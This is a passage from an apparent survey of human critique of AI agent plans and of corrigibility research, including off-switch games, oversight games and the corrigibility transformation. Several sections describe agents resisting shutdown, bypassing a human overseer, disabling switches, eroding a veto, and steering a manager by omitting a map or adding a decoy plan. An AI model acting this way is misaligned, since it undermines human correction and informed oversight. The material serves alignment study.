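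Resemblance to a human plan is therefore a poor measure of a revision's quality. But if a person had approved the original plan, the agent would now be following a plan they had not approved. Failures on the websites triggered the revisions in this experiment, and nobody critiqued the plans. The main results come from one small model, GPT-5-nano, which wrote, carried out and judged the plans, although the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand.

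### Translating remarks into constraints

If a planner misunderstands a critique, its revised plan can be valid and still not be what the person wanted. Such mistakes are hard to notice because few managers can read formal constraints. *PlanCritic* (Burns, Hughes and Sycara, 2024) describes a system that searches for better constraints when a language model may have mistranslated a remark. In the test problem, vessels must find and remove debris from a waterway so that another vessel can tow a stranded ship to a dock.

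1. A conventional planner computes a plan, and the system shows it to the user with a summary.
2. The user comments in ordinary words, for example that the scout vessel should visit the end point only once.
3. GPT-4 restates the comment using the names in the planner's model, then translates it into PDDL constraints. A constraint may require something to be true throughout the plan, at some point, or at the end.
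4. A genetic algorithm makes many altered copies of these constraints by randomly adding, removing or changing some of them. The planner computes a plan for each copy.
5. A neural network scores how well each plan satisfies the user's comments.
6. The algorithm keeps the versions with the best scores, combines and alters them to produce new ones, and repeats the process.

If the user has made n comments, the score of a plan P is

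$$R(P,F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nu(P, f_i)$$

where ν is 1 if the network judges that the plan satisfies comment $f_i$ and 0 otherwise. This score is the learned reward that guides the search. A revised account of the system, *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance* (2024), gives the details. The researchers trained the network on 22,250 automatically generated examples, and its judgements were right 75% of the time on examples held back from training. The algorithm kept 20 versions at a time and stopped after three generations, or earlier if a plan scored 100%.

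In a small user study, participants expressed six given objectives in their own words. The system produced a correct plan in 15 of 20 attempts, compared with 11 of 20 using GPT-4's translation alone. The search corrected eight of the nine wrong translations but introduced errors into four of the eleven correct ones. In three of those four cases, the objective needed several constraints, and the network accepted a plan that met only some of them, such as one that removed only one of two pieces of debris.

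The revised account reports a larger test with 277 comments, which a language model produced by rephrasing nine requests. The search raised the share of correct plans from 32% to 48%, but the effect varied greatly between requests.

| Request | Correct with translation alone | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| Scout reaches the end point before the debris vessel moves | 16 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Step 6 happens before step 5 | 0 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
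| Remove all underwater debris | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| All vessels finish at the dock | 28 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

On a second planning problem, which involved scheduling satellite measurements, the search raised the share from 6% to 34%.

Burns and colleagues attribute the failures to the network's false approvals and to searches that found no acceptable plan within three generations. The scoring rule also makes the search harder. In these tests, each plan had to satisfy a single comment, so its score was either 0 or 1. A plan that almost satisfied the comment scored the same as one that failed completely, so the algorithm had to keep trying variations until the network approved one.

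Showing the person both plans might work better than letting the network decide. For 166 of the 277 comments, or 60%, the translation alone or the search gave a correct plan, so someone who could recognise the correct plan would do better than either method. Favier, La and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a system that also translates comments into constraints and then shows the user a simulation of the resulting plan, so the user can check the effect of a constraint without reading it.

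### Asking why the plan isn't different

A person may dislike part of a plan without knowing whether the alternative they have in mind is better. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) treat a question about a plan as a request to try an alternative. They showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. In about 90% of these, people asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. Most often, in 75 questions, they asked why the plan included an action at all.

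Suppose the depot manager asks why van 12 passes the school at 11pm rather than before 10pm. The planner adds a constraint that van 12 must pass before 10pm, solves the problem again, and shows her both schedules. If the new one delivers three fewer parcels on time, that explains the original choice. She can accept the new schedule, keep the old one, or ask another question that adds another constraint. If the original schedule wasn't optimal, her suggestion might be better.

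The exchange ends when the user is satisfied with the explanation or with one of the plans, or is convinced that their own plan is better than anything the planner can produce. Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the planner work from the same goal and the same description of what each action does, so this method can't correct a mistaken map. The comparison also covers only what the planner measures. It can show the manager that a quieter schedule delivers three fewer parcels, but not how much more sleep the pupils get.

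*RADAR-X* (2020) describes a planning interface that, when the user's suggested alternative is impossible, searches for the actions in it that can't occur together and prompts the user to remove one. It can instead show the largest parts of the suggestion that are still possible and let the user choose between them. Either search can be slow, because a suggestion with ten actions has 1,024 possible subsets.

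Users can also ask which of their wishes are compatible before suggesting a change. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) separates hard goals, which every plan must meet within a cost limit, from soft goals, which the user would like to meet. Its planner works out how the soft goals depend on one another. For example, it might show the manager that no schedule within her fuel budget can avoid the school, avoid overtime and deliver 950 parcels on time. She can then decide what to give up. The method doesn't require weights for the goals because it assumes that the user's preferences are difficult to elicit and that no utility function can express them.

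### Explaining the reward behind the plan

A plan can look right even though the agent chose it for the wrong reasons. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car that learns its reward from ranked examples of driving. In the examples, good drivers stop for people crossing the road with dogs, but no dog crosses alone. The car might learn to stop only when a person and a dog appear together, or to stop for either. Both rewards fit the examples, but a car that learned the first might not stop for a stray dog.

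In REVEALE, a tester picks a familiar situation and asks the agent to explain its reward there. The agent reports the reward and how much each feature, such as a dog or a person, contributes to it. If the tester rejects the explanation, the agent samples another reward that fits the examples and explains that one. The tester chooses the explanation closer to the right reasoning, or supplies the correct one. The agent then rules out every reward that conflicts with the tester's answer, picks the most probable of those left, and repeats the tests until it passes them all.

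The tester can therefore learn how the car would treat a stray dog from its reasoning about a dog with an owner. But the tester has to understand explanations given as lists of features and numbers. Like Benavent and Zanuttini's agent, REVEALE has no protection against a mistaken answer. And passing every test doesn't guarantee that the agent has found the intended reward, since several rewards may pass.

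### Plans that people can edit

People can often edit a language-model agent's plan directly. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, writes code and handles files. The agent first proposes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can rewrite steps, ask for a new plan or give feedback in words, and the agent starts only when the user accepts the plan. If it needs a new plan later, it asks for approval again.

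Magentic-UI attempted 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files or code. It completed 30.3% of the tasks alone, 42.6% with help from a simulated user that ran on a more capable model, and 51.9% with help from a simulated user that had a human-written solution method for each task. However, the user with the solution methods supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the gains don't show how much critique of the plan contributed.

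Twelve people then used Magentic-UI for an hour. Most edited its plans, usually to add personal preferences, and several felt it followed the plans faithfully. Three were disappointed that it didn't include their changes. Three found it excessive to have to approve the new plan after requesting a change. Four wanted to return to an earlier step, correct it and continue from there. Only five of the twelve said they would like to use the system frequently.

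*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also reports on twelve first-time users of Magentic-UI, all employees of a large technology company who already knew how such agents work. Someone without that background, such as a depot manager, might find the plans harder to judge.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts an agent inside a document editor for scientists. When a researcher highlights a question, the agent offers several plans for investigating it. The researcher picks one, edits its steps and decides which steps to do personally. If an edit means the later steps no longer fit, Cocoa replaces them. The researcher can also correct the result of a step, for instance by removing irrelevant papers, before the next step uses it.

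In a lab study, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window connected to the same agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (median 4 out of 5, versus 3 for the chat window), but ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed. The chat window had neither editable plans nor editable results, so the study can't show which of these features made Cocoa easier to steer.

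Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa in their own work for a week. Their ideas changed as results came in, and some wanted to keep the early steps as checkpoints while trying different later ones. One participant saw no need to repeat a literature search because the papers it had found were clearly relevant. Cocoa already keeps the earlier steps when it replans, but participants sometimes wanted to keep the replaced steps too, because their results could still be useful. Feng and colleagues suggest letting plans branch, so that a new version doesn't erase the old one.

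The Cocoa paper appeared at a major human-computer interaction conference in April 2026. Commercial research agents already had simpler versions of the same exchange. According to Feng and colleagues, Google's Deep Research can generate a new plan in response to written feedback.

### When to stop

Another round of critique is worthwhile if it is likely to improve the final plan enough to justify the time and effort it takes. With the new manager who picks the wrong schedule 20% of the time, offering the fast and cheap schedules was worth 8.4, 1.4 more than running the compromise without asking. If she picks the fast one, a second comparison adds only 0.32, assuming her mistakes are independent. If she picks the fast one again, a third comparison adds nothing, because the fast schedule would remain the best choice whatever she answered.

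If each round carries a one-point penalty, the scheduler should therefore ask once and act. But looking only one round ahead can make it stop too soon. With a penalty of half a point per round, a second comparison isn't worthwhile by itself, but it becomes worthwhile if the scheduler will ask a third time whenever the first two answers disagree. This raises the expected gain to about 0.77, against an expected penalty of 0.66.

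Like the value of a menu, these calculations ignore concerns missing from the scheduler's model. Before the manager mentioned the school, the scheduler would have underestimated the value of showing her a schedule. A person should therefore be able to continue the exchange even when the agent calculates no benefit from it, as in Magentic-UI, where planning continues until the user accepts the plan. But an agent that requires approval for every small revision wastes people's time and may lead them to approve plans without reading them.

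### When critiques contradict one another

If the new manager picks the fast schedule once and the cheap one next time, her answers cancel out. The probability that she wants speed returns to 50%, and the compromise is again the best choice. This is reasonable if one of her answers was a mistake. If she changed her mind, the later answer should count for more, so the scheduler should ask her which happened.

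Agents that learn from other evidence as well as human feedback depend less on that feedback being consistent. In *A Human-Centered Data-Driven Planner-Actor-Critic Architecture via Logic Programming*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2019) combined planning with learning from both human feedback and rewards from the environment, and they report that their agent was robust to inconsistent and misleading feedback. As with Judah and colleagues' method, the drawback for a negotiable agent is that it may also discount a correct comment about something the reward leaves out.

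Contradictory constraints cause a different problem. Suppose the depot manager has closed the school road at night and now demands that at least 965 parcels arrive on time. The best schedule with the road closed delivers 955, so no schedule meets both demands. If the scheduler penalised violations instead of forbidding them, it would always find a schedule, but the manager might not realise that the schedule broke one of her rules.

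*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system that explains such conflicts. The planner works out which goals conflict and which ones the user could drop to make the task possible. A language model instructed to rely on these results then answers the user's questions. The user can only choose which goals to enforce, and dropping a goal can resolve a conflict but never create one. At the depot, such a system would tell the manager that she can reopen the road or drop the target. If the scheduler also let her change the numbers, she could keep the road closed and lower the target to 955.

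## Why an agent would wait for a critique

A scheduler that revises plans well is of little use if it dispatches the vans before the manager has read the schedule. Its designer can program it to wait, but an agent that searches for the highest-scoring course of action may find a way around that rule, because a plan is more likely to go ahead if nobody can veto it. The agent will wait more reliably if waiting raises the score it is trying to maximise.

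An agent that takes its reward as given gains nothing by waiting for a critique. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that even an agent unsure which of several rewards is correct can plan for their average and lose nothing, as long as it has no way to learn more. A person's critique gives the agent a way to learn more, so it can have a reason to wait.

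In an assistance game, a person and an agent share one reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the agent has to infer it from the person's orders, choices and corrections. The older name is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where "inverse" means inferring a reward from behaviour. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) credit Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) with introducing the idea independently. Leike and colleagues' agent learns a reward first and then maximises it, whereas an agent in an assistance game uses a single policy for both learning and acting, so it can wait for the person's answer whenever that answer is worth more than acting at once.

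### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game. A robot has one action in mind, worth U to the person. The person knows U, and the robot has only a probability for each value it might take. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

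A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Waiting yields the larger of U and 0, which is never less than either, so its average value is at least as high as that of acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The argument is the same as for the value of information in choosing a menu.

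Suppose a plan is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) | 2.8 |
| Waits for a possible veto | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Waits, and the person can redirect it to a plan worth 4 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 | 7.6 |

The veto adds 3.2, which is the harm it prevents (0.4 × 8). The last row assumes that the agent had not found the plan worth 4 before the person suggested it, just as the depot's scheduler had not found schedule D. A critique can therefore be worth more to the agent than a veto, because it can supply a better plan as well as stop a bad one.

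All of this depends on the person's decision being connected to U. If the off switch worked at random and let the plan go ahead half the time, waiting would be worth only 1.4.

### When the person makes mistakes

If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting for a veto is worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) \;-\; 0.4 \times 8\,e \;=\; 6 - 9.2e$$

If the person can only veto the plan, waiting is worth 4.16 when their error rate, e, is 0.2. Acting without waiting is worth 2.8, so the agent prefers to wait unless e is above about 0.35. If the person can also redirect the agent to a replacement plan, worth 4 whether the original plan was good or bad, waiting is worth 7.6 − 8.4e. That is 5.92 when e is 0.2, and it stays above 2.8 until e reaches about 0.57. A mistaken redirection loses less value than a mistaken veto because the agent still does something useful.

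Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a version of the logistic model, in which people seldom make expensive mistakes. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they proved that the gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\dot{\pi}(U)$ is how quickly the probability of approval rises as U rises, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's approval follows the true value closely. The second term is the value that would be lost if the overruling happened at random.

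Their example of an agent that should not wait is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the child should not be able to switch the car off.

An agent that is certain of its goal has no reason to tolerate mistaken critiques. If it is sure the same plan is worth exactly 2.8 and expects a mistaken veto with probability 0.2, waiting is worth 2.24, so it acts. It would lose 0.56 by waiting, whereas the uncertain agent gains 1.36, even though both put the same average value on the plan. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot too certain of what an irrational person wants has less incentive to let that person switch it off. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the person's utilities from what the person communicates, and uncertainty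 is a necessary condition for leaving the switch alone when the person is not fully rational. Uncertainty is not sufficient, since the uncertain agent in the example still acts if the person errs 40% of the time.

A designer could make the agent too uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that received noisy evidence of each customer's preferences. The robots were most useful when they were exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened their incentive to wait but made them less useful, and the loss was steeper when they had more actions to choose from. An underconfident scheduler with dozens of possible schedules might have trouble picking one worth showing.

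### Four ways to lose the incentive

Learning weakens the agent's reason to wait. If experience raises the probability that the plan is good from 0.6 to 0.95, acting is worth 9.1 and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9.5. The agent then stops waiting if the manager's error rate is above about 4%, compared with 35% before. If the 95% is accurate, acting without a critique is reasonable because the agent rarely needs help. But if the agent is confident only because its model leaves out noise, it stops consulting the manager when she has useful information to give.

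Repetition causes a different problem. The off-switch game lasts one round, so switching off forfeits no later reward, but in a repeated game it can. For example, a scheduler might have 100 nights to plan. On the first evening it proposes a schedule, and the manager tells it to switch off. It infers that this schedule is bad, but it has another with an even chance of being worth 1 point a night. If it ignores the instruction, stays on without acting, and shows her the second schedule the next evening, it expects 49.5 points over the remaining 99 nights, compared with none if it switches off.

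The remedy is to let the user reject one schedule without switching the scheduler off. The scheduler can then treat "not this schedule" as a request for another proposal. If she chooses "switch off" instead, a scheduler that treats her judgement as reliable will infer that none of its possible proposals is worth having, so it has no reason to stay on. The loop of proposal and critique already separates these two answers. The remedy still assumes that she judges future proposals correctly, which is much harder than judging one schedule.

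The result also requires that feedback carry no penalty, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In the example with a 20% error rate, the agent stops asking once the penalty for a question exceeds 1.36 points. Dividing a plan into small steps makes each one easier to judge, but it requires more questions, which raises the total penalty. If a perfect judge had to approve 60 delivery rounds one by one, at 0.1 points each, the total penalty of 6 points would exceed the 3.2 points that the veto is worth. An agent that accounts for people's time will therefore sometimes act on an uncertain plan without asking.

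Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note the fourth weakness in their conclusion. In their model, the person is the only source of information about the goal. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source, and decide for itself. If a file of residents' complaints showed for certain whether the example plan was good, an agent that bypassed the manager and read the file would expect 6 points, compared with 4.16 for waiting for a manager who errs 20% of the time. Bypassing her would do no harm if the file were complete and the agent understood it, but if either assumption failed, she would have no chance to correct the agent.

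### When each side knows something the other doesn't

A person who sees only part of the situation can give a rational but unhelpful answer. In Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, the person and the agent share a payoff and the person reasons perfectly, but they see different facts.

Their main example is about deleting files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The agent has some code that is equally likely to suit only the old version (legacy code) or only the new one (modern code), and only the agent knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

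| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1, because nothing happens | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person learns nothing about the code from its waiting. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the person agrees. The average value over the four cases is 1.

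The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields 3 or −1, and modern code yields 0 or 5, for an average of 7/4. Garber and colleagues state that this is the only optimal arrangement, so even an agent that has exactly the same goals as the person should sometimes act without permission.

If either side's observations add nothing to what the other side sees, the better-informed side can provably make every decision without loss. In some games, however, giving the person more information, or the agent less, makes the agent defer less often in optimal play. Limited communication can have the same effect, although more information or communication never lowers the best payoff the two can achieve.

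The decision is simpler when the agent can tell the person everything it has observed, because the person can then safely make all the decisions. In the file example, an agent that says which kind of code it has can always wait, and the pair then averages 2, which is better than either arrangement above. A negotiable agent therefore has more reason to wait if it can show the person the relevant facts along with the plan, though a delivery schedule may involve too many facts to show.

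### Obedience and value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives orders rather than answering proposals. In each round, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to comply. The true reward is a weighted sum of the action's features. The person knows the weights but sometimes orders the wrong action, with errors that follow a logistic model. The robot learns about the weights from the orders.

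"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares a robot that always obeys with one that estimates how much a person values each feature of an action, then takes the action that looks best. If the robot's model is correct, the best possible estimating robot does at least as well as the obedient one in every round, and the two behave identically only if the person never errs. After many orders, the estimating robot obeys only when the person has ordered the best available action. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, less reliable people eventually benefited more from a robot that could disobey, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

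The conclusion changes if the robot's model lacks something the person cares about, because the robot then disobeys more often than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. In the depot example, a scheduler that records only on-time parcels can explain an order for schedule A, from a manager who wants as many as possible, or for C, from one who wants as few as possible. No weight it could give those parcels makes D the best of the four schedules, so if the manager orders D, the scheduler can only treat her order as a mistake, and it runs A.

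Irrelevant extra features are far less harmful. They make the robot more obedient than necessary at first, but it still eventually learns to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features.

They also found that the robot's behavior depends on how it estimates the weights. A robot that picks the weights under which the person's orders are most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate) is at least as likely to follow a first order as any other estimating robot. Its actions also don't depend on how error-prone it thinks the person is, because a wrong assumption about this only rescales the estimated weights. The theoretically optimal robot, which averages over all possible weights, has neither property.

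The first property allows a test for missing features:

1. The robot obeys every order during a trial period. In the simulations this lasted ten orders.
2. For each of these orders, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would then have chosen the same action.
3. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks a feature, and it goes on obeying. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement.

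With this test, the robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The depot's scheduler would fail the test once the manager had ordered D a few times. But failing would only show that something is missing, and the scheduler would still have to ask her what it is.

### The Oversight Game

In all these models, the agent's willingness to wait depends on its uncertainty about what the person wants. Overman and Bayati do not require this uncertainty. They take a trained agent whose policy they cannot change and add a second policy that decides only when to consult a person. Each step of the exchange has three stages.

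1. The trained agent proposes an action.
2. The new policy chooses to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*. At the same time, and without seeing that choice, the person chooses to *trust* or *oversee*.
3. If the agent asked and the person chose to oversee, the person can let the action stand, replace it, or shut the agent down. In every other case, the action goes ahead.

The person therefore cannot override an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this design to represent situations where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible, so safety depends on the agent's own reasons for asking.

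Their main theorem concerns an agent that considers playing instead of asking in one particular state. Under two assumptions, if the switch benefits the agent, it cannot harm the person. The first assumption is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, which means that the two values share a common part Φ:

$$V^{\text{agent}} = \Phi + K^{\text{agent}}, \qquad V^{\text{person}} = \Phi + K^{\text{person}}$$

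The agent's policy cannot affect $K^{\text{agent}}$, and the person's policy cannot affect $K^{\text{person}}$. So if playing instead of asking raises the agent's value by 3, it also raises Φ by 3. Under the second assumption, called ask-burden, the person's private term $K^{\text{person}}$ does not fall when the agent stops asking, so the person also gains at least 3.

The second assumption would fail if the manager were a trainee who learned the roads by answering the scheduler's questions. If being asked were worth 5 to her and the agent gained 3 by playing instead of asking, she would be 2 worse off. Weaker guarantees still hold when the assumption is only slightly violated. For example, if the two values never differ by more than δ, the person still benefits whenever the agent gains more than 2δ by playing.

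Giving the agent and the person the same reward is the easiest way to satisfy both assumptions, and it makes the theorem almost trivial. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward with a penalty for every unsafe action, every question and every act of oversight. They prove that if the agent and the person can avoid unsafe actions entirely, some pair of policies does so with the least possible oversight, and neither side can reduce oversight further on its own without giving up safety. If each replacement action lowers expected future reward on the original task by at most ε, the total loss on that task is at most ε/(1 − γ).

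They tested this on a grid where a trained agent's usual route ran through lava that was not there in training. The overseer knew only how to avoid lava, and replaced the proposed action with a random safe one. The penalty was 50 points for entering lava and 0.1 each for a question and an act of oversight. Leaving aside later effects, oversight therefore reduced the expected penalty whenever the chance of lava was above 0.4%. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the two policies settled on intervening in 28% of steps.

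A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which a language-model assistant handles tools such as email or a smart lock and the user's request leaves out something important. In one, the user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer stepped in at 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively.

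The overseer was also a language model, trained on the same reward as the agent, so the figures show that two programs can learn to coordinate. A human overseer who was tired or in a hurry might not learn the same habits. The reward also requires someone to list the unsafe actions in advance. If the depot's designers had not listed driving past the school, the agent would have had no reason to ask about it.

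### When asking is worthwhile

In the Oversight Game, nobody has private information. Tong (2026) changes this in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, where only the person knows her own reward and only the agent knows how good its proposal is. Tong's game is a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which actions do not affect later situations. This simplification lets Tong calculate exactly when the agent should ask.

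In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors detect a failing bracket, which the operator cannot see from the floor. For this operator, the grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. Before hearing anything from the robot, she believes that the shelf is faulty with probability 0.3, so she expects

$$0.7 \times 430 + 0.3 \times (-840) = 49$$

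Since 49 is more than the 0 she would get from stopping the robot, she trusts it. She would intervene only if she thought the probability of a fault was above 430/1270, or about 0.34. Asking a question carries a 100-point penalty, and the robot expects her to allow the grab even if it asks, so it says nothing and the shelf collapses.

The outcome changes if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault. The robot does not know whether it is dealing with this kind of operator, and gives that a probability b of 0.5. When the shelf is faulty, asking is worthwhile if the harm it can expect to prevent exceeds the cost of the question:

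$$b \;>\; \frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{840 - c_{\text{oversee}}}$$

Oversight itself carries no penalty in the example, so the threshold is 100/840, or about 0.12. At 0.5 the robot should ask, and the pair then averages 96 points more than if the robot never asked. The operator's initial belief of 0.3 does not appear in the condition because she learns about the fault from the question.

If the robot asked before every grab, its questions would carry no information, and the operator would go back to expecting 49 and letting it proceed. A scheduler that requests approval for every trivial revision has the same problem. Tong also examined repeated rounds and found two ways the operator's belief could move towards the better arrangement. She can learn from the outcomes of past grabs, or from the robot's earlier questions, in which case her response lags one round behind.

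### Removing the gain from avoiding correction

In an assistance game, the agent must already be trying to maximise the person's reward, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts from any goal, even a mistaken one, and constructs a corrigible version of it, meaning one that gives the agent no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown.

Agents have a reason to resist updates because a goal is less likely to be achieved once the agent stops pursuing it. One earlier proposal, utility indifference, gave the agent as much utility for shutting down as it expected from carrying on. According to Hudson, this could encourage the agent to manipulate its own beliefs so that it expected a high utility just before shutting down. His construction has three parts:

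1. **A free refusal.** With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject any update that arrives. Rejecting costs nothing, so spending effort on preventing updates is wasteful.
2. **A predicted reward.** The agent estimates how much long-term reward each action would earn under the original goal *if it rejected updates*. It receives that estimate as its reward straight away, whether or not it actually rejects them, and gives no weight to later rewards.
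3. **A small bonus for accepting.** This decides between two choices that would otherwise be equally good.

Suppose an agent's task is worth 10. It can unplug its off switch, which lowers its reward by 2. It expects the person to stop it unless it unplugs the switch or rejects the request. The bonus is 1.

| Choice | Original goal, with free refusal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
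| Do the task, accept updates | 0 | 11 |
| Unplug the switch, reject updates | 8 | 8 |
| Unplug the switch, accept updates | 8 | 9 |

The transformed goal favours doing the task in the same way as the original goal, but accepting the update instead of rejecting it. Hudson proves that the transformed agent performs as well as the original until the first update signal arrives. The proof requires that the original goal places no intrinsic value on its own survival, and that the environment doesn't react to which goal the agent has. Preventing updates must also have some downside for the agent, since the transformation doesn't discourage actions that prevent updates without one.

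Hudson tested the method on two small grids. In the first, the agent had to cross two tiles on its way to a goal, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile represented a legitimate shutdown command and the other an illegitimate one, and the agent could press a button to disable either. With both tiles active at the start, the results over 64 training runs were as follows.

| Training method | Accepted legitimate shutdown | Rejected legitimate shutdown |
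|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 78% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6% | 78% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 75% |
| No ability to reject | 0% | 0% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 0% |

The transformed agent's 89% is almost the maximum, because the legitimate tile sends its signal only 90% of the time. Agents that could not reject shutdown often disabled the legitimate tile instead. When neither tile was active, the transformed agent always reached the goal.

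In the second test, the agent earned points for picking any fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. On the grids with the most fruit, the transformed agent accepted the update 98% of the time, compared with 5% for the standard agent. Agents that couldn't reject updates learned to avoid the supervised fruit. A large reward for being updated worked nearly as well as the transformation on these grids, but agents trained with it often ignored a ripe fruit beside them and sought supervised fruit to trigger the update.

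Both grids are tiny. An agent that accepts corrections also doesn't necessarily help people make good ones. The transformation gives the agent no reason to show alternatives or to warn the manager about the school, unless the original goal already provides one. Hudson also notes that permanent damage may occur before an update arrives.

### Keeping a plan open after approval

Approval at the start can weaken an agent's reason to accept later criticism. In the earlier example, the plan had a 60% chance of being good and the person erred 20% of the time. Once she approves it, the probability that it is good rises to about 86%. Carrying on is then worth 7.43, while giving her a second chance to veto the plan, with the same error rate and no new information, is worth 6.63. The agent does better not to ask again unless her error rate has fallen below about 12%, perhaps because she has learned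 something since.

If she could redirect the agent to the plan worth 4, a second consultation would be worth 7.77, so the agent would still gain from it. This assumes that the agent can change course halfway through, which depends on the plan. The agent chooses that plan before it knows what the later critique will be.

Suppose a scheduler can dispatch every van at six o'clock or hold some back until nine, which loses 1 point. By nine, the manager will know whether the schedule is good (worth 10, with probability 0.6) or bad (worth −8). If vans have been held back, she can replace a bad schedule with one worth 4. Holding vans back is therefore worth 7.6 − 1, or 6.6, if she reviews the schedule at nine, while dispatching them all is worth 2.8. But a scheduler that treats her approval at six as final doesn't plan for further critique, so it calculates a value of only 1.8 for holding vans back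 and dispatches them all. It is still obeying her, but it ignores the possibility that she might change her mind, and so gives no value to being able to respond. A designer can avoid this by making the agent include later critiques in its planning, as in the calculation that gives 6.6, or by reserving certain decisions until a fixed time.

An agent that considers its goal settled has a further reason to close off later input. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that such an agent treats a person's power to override it as a risk, whatever its goal, because an override might stop it from achieving that goal. Including human welfare in the goal doesn't remove the incentive to weaken this power, since the agent can make a veto less likely without hurting anyone. In the extreme case, people formally keep a veto but can never use it effectively. Clark accepts that the argument doesn't apply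 to agents that are genuinely uncertain about their objectives, and it is an open question how many real systems it does apply to.

One response is to reward the agent for keeping the off switch working, so that whether it does so doesn't depend on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this with a penalty based on whether the switch still functions, and defines a switch as functional if an agent that waits and receives an "off" reply ends up off. This test would catch a scheduler that disconnected its stop button, but not one that left the button connected and dispatched every van at six, because pressing the button at nine, after the vans had left, would still switch off the scheduler.

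## How proposals can steer the people who judge them

An agent that waits for a person's verdict can still influence it, because the agent chooses which plans she sees and how to describe them. If the depot's scheduler had shown the manager only the totals for schedule A, without the map, she would probably have accepted it, and 970 parcels would have arrived on time instead of 955. A scheduler that can predict her objection and earns a point for each parcel delivered on time therefore gains 15 points by leaving out the map. The robot in the off-switch game can't influence the person's verdict this way, because she already knows what the plan is worth.

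### A menu built to produce one answer

Suppose the scheduler would earn more from schedule F, and the manager can't decide between F and G. The scheduler adds H.

| Schedule | Parcels on time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| F | 960 | £9,000 |
| G | 920 | £7,000 |
| H | 950 | £9,500 |

Plan F dominates plan H because it delivers more parcels for less money. Plan G delivers fewer parcels than H, so it doesn't dominate H. H is a decoy that nobody should choose, but it makes F look like good value. Psychologists have often found that such decoys draw people towards the dominating option, though the effect doesn't appear in every setting. H adds nothing to the menu's expected utility of selection for a person who always picks the plan she likes best.

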